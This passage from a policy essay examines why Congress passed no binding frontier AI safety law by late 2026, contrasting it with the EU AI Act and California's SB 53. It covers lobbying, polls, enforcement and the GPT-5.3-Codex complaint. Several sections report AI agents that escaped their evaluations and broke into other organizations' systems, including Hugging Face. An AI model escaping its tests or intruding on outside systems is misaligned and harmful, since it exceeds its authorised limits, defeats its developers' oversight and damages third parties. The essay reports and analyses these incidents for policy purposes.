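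OpenAI asked Congress at different times for licensing, a voluntary system and mandatory rules, but Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December 2026. Several large companies wanted Congress to block state laws in 2025, and it refused. If the industry controlled Congress, it should have got at least one of these things. A weaker theory fits better, that companies could help stop a bill but could not get one passed. Stopping a bill is easier because one committee chair can often do it by not holding a vote.

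### China and the change of president

Those who cited China argued that the race was too close for the United States to slow its companies down. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden American developers with European-style rules.

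Lehane's 2025 submission argued that state laws put American developers at a disadvantage because they "are easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". He cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, though he thought R1 was at best on par with several American models.

The point about enforcement is partly right, since a state attorney general can investigate a company in San Francisco more easily than one in Hangzhou. But the same is true of most laws, and a legislature can write one that applies to any company serving American customers. The size of the burden also matters. People used the China argument against both a duty to publish a safety plan and a delay in releasing a developer's best model, though the duty to publish would probably cost a large developer much less.

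Eighteen months later, Lehane drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same aim. He wrote that the country "cannot win the AI era on capability alone", because people and governments will not adopt technology they don't trust. Concern about China can support either more or less regulation, so a politician who cites it still has to explain why a particular rule would slow American companies enough to matter.

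The change of president explains much of what happened in 2025, including the repeal of Biden's order and the pressure on states. Axios reported that talk of regulating frontier companies had been "largely drowned out by the White House's desire to see them succeed". A president hostile to regulation also discourages members of Congress from spending months on a bill he may veto. But Congress hadn't passed a frontier safety law in 2023 or 2024 either, when the president supported legislation.

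Some critics attribute the White House's position to lobbying. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, described Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws as "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants", according to Raw Story. The order did give several companies some of what they had requested. But Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before OpenAI sent its submission, which began by quoting Trump's January order. OpenAI may therefore have adapted its requests to Trump's policy as much as it influenced that policy.

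### Disagreement over what to regulate, and who should do it

The fight over preemption, or whether federal law should displace stricter state law, may be part of a broader disagreement among members of Congress about which laws they want. A Congress divided in this way would produce many proposals and broadly agree that something must be done, but disputes over details would decide whether a bill passed. The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 fit this description, and the dispute over preemption helped to stop the 2022 bill.

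AI has the same problem with the states and the added problem of belonging to no single policy area. Hoefer compared it to semiconductors, telecoms, defense and social media "all at the same time", since it raises questions of export control, infrastructure, government purchasing and liability. Each of these questions interests different committees, and Marchant predicted in 2019 that AI would be hard to regulate for this reason.

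Committee leaders were still fighting over jurisdiction on AI at the end of 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over him as their leader.

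Even supporters of federal testing disagreed about who should do it. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who favored having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models mostly in the open. Ball feared that the classified process in Trump's June order could turn into compulsory licensing, though for someone who wants licensing that would be a reason to support the process.

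A central dispute between the campaign groups, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, was whether a national system should take precedence over state laws. Congress was divided over the same question. This suggests that industry influence and disagreement in Congress are partly the same explanation, because when companies insist on preemption as a condition of a federal law, they give members something else to disagree about.

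Disagreement in Congress is a better explanation for inaction from 2023 on than for inaction in earlier years, when hardly anyone had proposed a frontier safety law. It also counts against the causal claim, because members who argue about which level of government should make binding rules have mostly accepted that some level should.

### What voters wanted

Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that voters were wary of AI, so contentment with self-regulation is an unlikely explanation for Congress's inaction. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, found about twice as many pessimists as optimists. Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary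 of AI* (2026) reports an NBC News poll in which neither party had most voters' confidence on AI policy.

| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | 5,023 adults | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | About 50% more concerned than excited; about 10% more excited |
| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | Online panel | Optimism or pessimism about AI's long-term impact on society | 39% pessimistic, 18% optimistic, 29% not sure |
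| NBC News, March 2026 | Registered voters | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% said they do; 34% said the opposite |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | About two-thirds said more harm |

The NBC results don't prove that opinion worsened between March and November, because the questions and the groups surveyed differed. None of the four questions was about a law on frontier AI models. Someone who worries about AI might want rules on deepfakes, help for workers who lose their jobs, or no new law at all.

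Until 2026, voters also gave AI little weight. In an NBC poll from late 2025, 26% named constitutional rights as the most important issue for their midterm vote, 23% democracy, 16% the cost of living and 10% health insurance premiums (*Midterm Vote Motivations* (2025)). At most a quarter named any other issue, including AI. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, although AI had risen faster than any other issue over the previous year. A member of Congress who ignored AI safety in 2024 or 2025 was therefore unlikely to lose many votes over it.

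This changed during 2026, largely because of data centers. In the NBC exit poll on November 3, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). Democrats won large majorities in both chambers.

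The result does not show support for a frontier safety law. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo had polled 1,000 adults in August and found that 65% opposed a data center in their own community. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% utility bills and 13% distrust of AI or the industry. A law requiring developers to test their models would not address concerns about the water supply, for example.

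Voters also had larger concerns. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, driven partly by frustration over the economy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important one.

Members of Congress can still treat the November result as a mandate. Before the new Congress met, more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond when AI systems malfunction. Politicians act on what they believe voters want, and after November more of them had reason to believe voters wanted action on AI.

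### Which explanations fit the timing

Before 2023, Congress had few proposals to consider, AI companies did little lobbying and most voters weren't thinking about AI. Low public demand and Congress's ordinary reluctance to legislate are enough to explain federal inaction in those years.

The years 2023 and 2024 are a better test of these explanations because conditions for legislation were about as favorable as they had ever been. The president wanted a law, senators from both parties supported a new agency, and OpenAI publicly asked for licensing, but Congress still passed no binding AI safety law. Trump's policies and the super PACs came too late to explain this. The explanations that fit best are gridlock, disagreement over what to regulate, and voters who worried about AI but seldom voted on the issue. Lobbying was growing fast and may also have contributed.

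In 2025 the new administration became a strong obstacle to regulation. Its opposition explains the loss of Biden's reporting rule, which gridlock does not explain. During 2026 public concern rose and OpenAI asked for mandatory rules, which weakened the explanations based on low public concern and industry opposition. The remaining explanations were the president's opposition to strict regulation and the continuing argument in Congress about preemption.

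Lobbying grew during the years in which Congress failed to act, but this doesn't show that lobbying caused the inaction, because companies also lobby more when they expect Congress to act. The number of AI lobbyists jumped in 2023, the year senators began seriously discussing licenses. The threat of a law could therefore have caused the spending, while something else stopped the law. Events in 2026 also fit this explanation. After the government halted the launch of an Anthropic model in June, the Financial Times listed rules on the release of new models among the companies' main lobbying concerns.

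To separate the two, a researcher would want to know what members thought before and after they heard from lobbyists or received campaign support. Congress held no floor votes on frontier safety duties, so researchers cannot compare the votes of members who had the industry's support with those of similar members who did not.

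## The EU AI Act: the same companies under binding rules

Congress held too few votes to distinguish between these explanations, but the European Union regulated the same companies in the same years. It adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act on June 13, 2024. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, while the EU chose binding rules. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore have safety duties in the EU that no US federal statute imposes.

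### What developers must do

Some of the duties apply to every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The developer of such a model must document how it was trained and tested, and must show this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

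The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities advanced enough to threaten public health, safety or society on a large scale. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists that figure as under review. The European threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be covered in Europe but would have fallen below the American reporting threshold.

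According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which reproduces the legal text, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

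These duties easily meet the definition of a binding AI safety law. They go further than Biden's order because they require developers to run tests and reduce the risks they find. But developers do most of the testing themselves, and words such as "adequate" leave a lot open to interpretation.

The duties took effect in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The Act entered into force |
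| August 2, 2025 | Model duties began to apply |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission gained power to investigate, order corrections and fine |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2, 2025 |

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations (European Commission's *Article 101*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

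For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers for ignoring their duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes this gap. The outcome claim was still false in Europe from 2024, because it is about whether legislators pass a law, and the EU had passed one with a fixed date for enforcement. At the end of 2025, however, a strict reader could have called the duties binding only on paper.

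### The code of practice and who signed it

The EU left most of the detail to a code of practice, published on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

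The safety and security chapter looks a lot like the Seoul commitments. Under both, each company has a safety framework and sets risk limits in advance. The main difference is that the chapter's signatories must also give the AI Office their framework and a report on each covered model.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, so a developer that refuses to sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature is therefore weak evidence of goodwill, since signing was probably also cheaper than refusing.

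The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Euronews (2025). A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

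Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta had accepted both the White House and the Seoul commitments, so it did not object to safety promises in general. Perhaps it was less willing to make a promise that a regulator would use to judge compliance. Its complaint about scope could also be sincere, and refusing to sign did not exempt it from the Act.

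Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The accusation is partly right, because the law makes refusing inconvenient, but a large company could still decline, as Meta did. By making the complaint, the administration also conceded that the code was more than self-regulation.

Under the code, companies write their own frameworks, and no regulator approves a model before release, so a defender of self-regulation might claim part of the credit. The arrangement resembles what Marchant wanted in 2019, soft law with some outside enforcement. But the code gets most of its force from the Act, so it doesn't support the claim that companies need no law.

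### The Omnibus delay and American pressure

The EU also delayed part of the Act. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, approved an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect in July and postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those duties were due in August 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

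The delay is evidence that a binding law can weaken before anyone enforces it. But the postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay did not directly affect enforcement of the duties for AI models. The EU kept its model rules on schedule and delayed those for high-risk uses, which is almost the reverse of what Newsom recommended in his veto of SB 1047.

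The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, so it was not simply deregulation. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Companies may not put such systems on the EU market, a restriction the American TAKE IT DOWN Act does not contain.

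American pressure continued after the Act passed. Stan reported that Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google in a separate case. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Such threats could make the Commission slower to impose a large fine, or they could make it reluctant to appear to back down. Nobody outside the Commission can tell which effect is stronger.

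### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office began with a new enforcement team of 38 people, according to Fortune (2026). The team is small for supervising some of the world's richest companies, though it can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

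In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to August 29, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to August 24. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had skipped the office's informal talks. If a reply is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

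The Commission's power to compel companies may already have changed how they treat it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that once enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Stan reported on August 3 that Anthropic had shared the model after months of requests. The timing suggests the approaching deadline influenced Anthropic's decision, but OpenAI had cooperated without being compelled.

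The hardest case so far began in summer 2026, when agents from both companies escaped their tests and broke into other organizations' systems. Both companies briefed the Commission by the end of July, according to The Financial Express, and the Commission asked them for more information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had imposed no penalty on either company by then, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

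Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. On one reading, this puts a model still in testing outside the law. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and that requirement would have little effect if the duty began only at release.

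A Commission official took a middle position, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. This approach is sensible but legally awkward, because the testing exclusion does not mention escapes. The Commission's case would be easier if the model was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it.

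If the companies won this argument, European law would leave much of the danger a model poses before release to self-regulation. That is a serious gap for a model that can attack outside systems while its developer is still testing it.

### What two legislatures can and cannot show

The forecast that no legislature would pass a binding AI safety law was wrong. At most, it was right about the US federal government. Most of the people who gave the advice in 2016 and 2017 were writing about the United States, so it may be unfair to hold them to a worldwide claim. But their central argument, that companies can govern themselves, does not depend on the country.

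The comparison also weakens the causal claim. The leading developers had made the same public promises in the United States and Europe, so their conduct alone cannot explain why only one legislature acted. The claim could still hold if Europe had a lower tolerance for risk, but only if American lawmakers had said they were satisfied with the companies' record, and few did.

It is much harder to tell what did cause the difference, because the two systems differ in so many ways:

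- **Local industry:** of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Mistral is European, so EU legislators risked less damage to companies at home.
- **A single market:** the EU wrote the Act partly to stop its members from passing 27 different laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) generally prevents them from adding restrictions of their own unless it allows them to. American companies wanted the same uniformity, but Congress never agreed on the duties that would come with it.
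- **Procedure:** no president can veto an EU law.
- **Habit:** the EU already had a general privacy law, while Congress had repeatedly failed to pass one.

Any of these could have mattered more than opinions about self-regulation. One pair of cases can't separate them.

The Act's existence doesn't prove that self-regulation had failed. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments, so the decision to regulate AI came before anyone could judge whether companies would keep them. European legislators added the duties on general-purpose models later in the negotiations, but they may simply have preferred to act early.

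### Why good conduct is now harder to interpret

The Act also makes the American evidence harder to interpret. A developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. If the developer tests that model for biological risks to satisfy the AI Office, Americans get a tested model too, although no federal law required the test. Since August 2025, careful behavior by an American company could therefore be self-regulation, compliance with European law, or both.

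In the earlier illustration, a good audit had a probability of 0.7 if self-regulation works and 0.2 if it does not, so it raised the probability that self-regulation works from 50% to 78%. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that European law makes companies behave better even where self-regulation would have failed, so that the 0.2 becomes 0.5. The same audit then raises the probability only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. A foreign law can therefore make a good record much less informative about whether self-regulation works.

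The date of each piece of evidence therefore matters. Wang and colleagues scored documents published by the end of 2024, and the Seoul deadline fell in February 2025, both before the model duties applied. Both are fairly good tests of voluntary conduct, although the EU had already adopted the Act and companies could have been preparing for it. The grades in the June 2026 index are a weaker test, as are OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026, which came after the Commission had gained the power to fine the company. There is no evidence that the Commission asked for those pauses, but a company in talks with a regulator about a security failure has an extra reason to be careful.

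European law should not be credited with all of the companies' good conduct, however. More than 30 companies had not published a training summary a year after the duty began, so a duty without penalties evidently left companies a lot of choice about whether to comply. Some of the testing that leading developers did that year was probably voluntary in practice. The AI Office has now demanded the missing summaries, and if most of them appear, that would be a fairly direct measure of how much the threat of a fine adds.

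## California's SB 53: a frontier AI safety law in the companies' home state

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, a narrower law by the same author, Scott Wiener. It took effect in January 2026. A greater European dislike of risk can't explain why California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters, passed this law.

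### What the working group recommended

In June 2025, the working group that Newsom set up after the veto delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report set out eight principles for lawmakers and described its approach as "trust but verify". It took no position on any particular bill.

Most of the principles concern information. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to publish more about their models and the law to protect whistleblowers and independent evaluators. They also recommended a system for reporting harm after a model's release, and legal thresholds that officials could revise or replace as the technology changed.

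Medical regulators can often rely on randomized trials, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that. The group therefore accepted evidence from modeling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as from harms that had already occurred. On this view, a legislature can act before a model has hurt someone.

Bommasani and colleagues used the internet as one of their historical cases, concluding that early decisions about design and governance are hard to undo. Thierer and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the internet in 2017, arguing that lawmakers could deal with problems later. Another case was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers also know more about their products' risks than anyone else does, but this doesn't prove that they are hiding anything.

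The group concluded that the industry had not yet agreed on transparency norms and that key areas remained opaque. Wang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion when they scored the White House commitments.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Senate passed SB 53 on May 28, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The 37–0 vote is poor evidence of support for frontier regulation, because Senator Scott Wiener added the main transparency duties only in July. He based them on the working group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly passed a narrower version of the expanded bill on September 12.

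The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", defined as developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

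The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

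The main duties are:

- **Safety framework:** Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. It has to describe how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage the models their own staff use. They must review it every year, and they have 30 days to publish and justify any material change.
- **Transparency reports:** All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, by the time they release it. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results.
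- **Internal use:** Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months.
- **Incident reports:** All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
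- **Honesty:** Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
- **Whistleblowers:** Developers may not gag or punish employees responsible for managing critical risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

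The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

SB 53 therefore meets the definition of a binding AI safety law, but it sets no minimum level of safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company could comply fully by publishing an unambitious framework and following it.

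### What Wiener gave up

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| Developers covered | All developers of such models | All, but most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Harm at issue | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
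| Safety plan | Write before training, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Risk assessment | Test before release and keep detailed records | Publish summaries of tests done under the company's own framework |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
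| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the thresholds | A state agency could change the number of operations | A state agency can only advise the legislature |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in most rows, but it has two advantages. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its published promises, whereas SB 1047's main fines applied only when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. SB 53 also dropped the cost condition, so a cheaply trained model can be covered if it exceeds 10^26 operations. This partly addresses Newsom's objection that a cheap model might also be dangerous.

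Some of the cuts came late. In July 2025 the Assembly privacy committee voted 10–0 for a stronger version, with independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. Wiener then removed the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

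The committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill grew weaker after industry lobbying. Lobbying weakened the bill but did not stop it from becoming law. The evidence of industry influence is much clearer here than in Congress because lawmakers removed specific provisions after specific objections.

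Removing the audits also moved the bill further from the working group's advice, which emphasized independent evaluation. The revenue threshold did too, as the group had cautioned against basing thresholds on a company's size because a small company can build an influential and risky model.

### Why some companies accepted it

Anthropic supported the bill before it passed. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said it preferred a federal law but that progress in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It approved of requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047. It also said SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", so compliance would probably cost it little.

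Anthropic, which already had a safety framework, also told legislators that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic stood to gain from the law, which would burden less careful rivals more. But its prediction held up when, five months later, Anthropic itself weakened its promise to pause. SB 53 didn't prevent this because it lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

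OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless Wiener made further amendments.

In a joint letter, those three groups said they shared the goal of safe AI development. They wanted better protection for trade secrets and 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, and they objected that $1 million was too much for a paperwork error. They also argued that exempting smaller companies left "very real risks" unaddressed. They thus acknowledged that the risks exist, though this argument was at odds with their wish for a lighter law.

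Their letter came closest to the advice of 2016 on whistleblowers, whom they thought existing labor law already protected. The law may protect employees who report a crime. But as Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out, a company might break no law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, so an employee who reported it could have no protection. SB 53 protects some of these employees by making a breach of the framework illegal.

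### Company rules with legal force

A defender of self-regulation could approve of much of SB 53. Companies invented safety frameworks, and most of the subjects a framework must now cover were already in the Seoul commitments of 2024. In its findings, which AGORA includes with the text, the legislature credits the major developers with having "voluntarily established" the writing and publication of frameworks as best practice. The law also requires them to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

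On this reading, self-regulation worked as Hagemann hoped in 2016, when he recommended it as a "first step" toward standards. Companies experimented with safety policies before anyone else knew what one should contain, and legislators adopted the result. A legislature writing such rules from scratch in 2017 would probably have done worse.

The optimists of 2016 and 2017 expected companies both to write good rules and to follow them without a binding law. But in the same finding where it credited companies for their voluntary practice, the California legislature wrote that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is therefore required.

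That is stronger evidence against the causal claim than Congress provided. A bill's supporters usually write its findings, and many legislators may have voted for the bill without reading them. But they had to approve the text, and a legislator who thought self-regulation was working had an obvious reason to vote no.

California's law also weakens one of the main explanations for why the EU passed a binding AI safety law and Congress didn't, which is that EU legislators had little local industry to lose. California had a great deal to lose and legislated anyway. Democrats' large majorities in Sacramento may explain some of the gap between California and Congress. The companies' conduct can't explain it, because both legislatures were dealing with the same companies in the same year.

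Most of the content of SB 53 came from self-regulation, which the law made mandatory. How much that legal obligation adds depends on whether the state can enforce it.

### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in early February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The safeguards were meant to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

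OpenAI denied the violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It admitted its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

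Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI broke the law.

Before 2026, a dispute like this could have caused OpenAI some embarrassment. Now the company could face a fine, and a court could reject its reading of its own policy. The complaint was possible only because outsiders could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report, both of which the company had published.

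However, if a company can break the law by breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to make the framework vague or to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little, since a company must only adopt a plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. The retreat from promises to pause is consistent with this worry, but competition would explain it equally well, and OpenAI added its exception for competitors in April 2025, before Wiener put the main transparency duties into SB 53.

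### The incident the law didn't cover

SB 53 faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems. The state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), yet the breach looks like the kind of event an incident-reporting law is for.

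The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four categories:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

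A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone can easily fall outside all four categories of reportable incident. The late amendments may have contributed to this gap, since they limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. That limit defeats much of the purpose of incident reporting, which is to learn from failures before they kill people. Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

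OpenAI made its role public anyway. This disclosure came from self-regulation rather than the binding law, which gives the companies' position some support. That support is limited because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by staying silent.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law so that developers would monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to many policymakers. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now claimed to support SB 53, given how it had behaved while the bill was pending.

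### What the state did next

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, which he could do without SB 53's reporting rule, and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

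A subpoena requires a company to respond but does not establish that it broke the law. Bonta's announcement referred to California laws in general and did not accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53. The investigation is therefore better evidence that existing law applies to AI developers, as the 2016 commenters expected, than that SB 53 works.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a fair description of the first year, when nobody had a duty to inspect the companies' records. A watchdog based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on public documents, and the Hugging Face investigation followed an incident that was already in the news.

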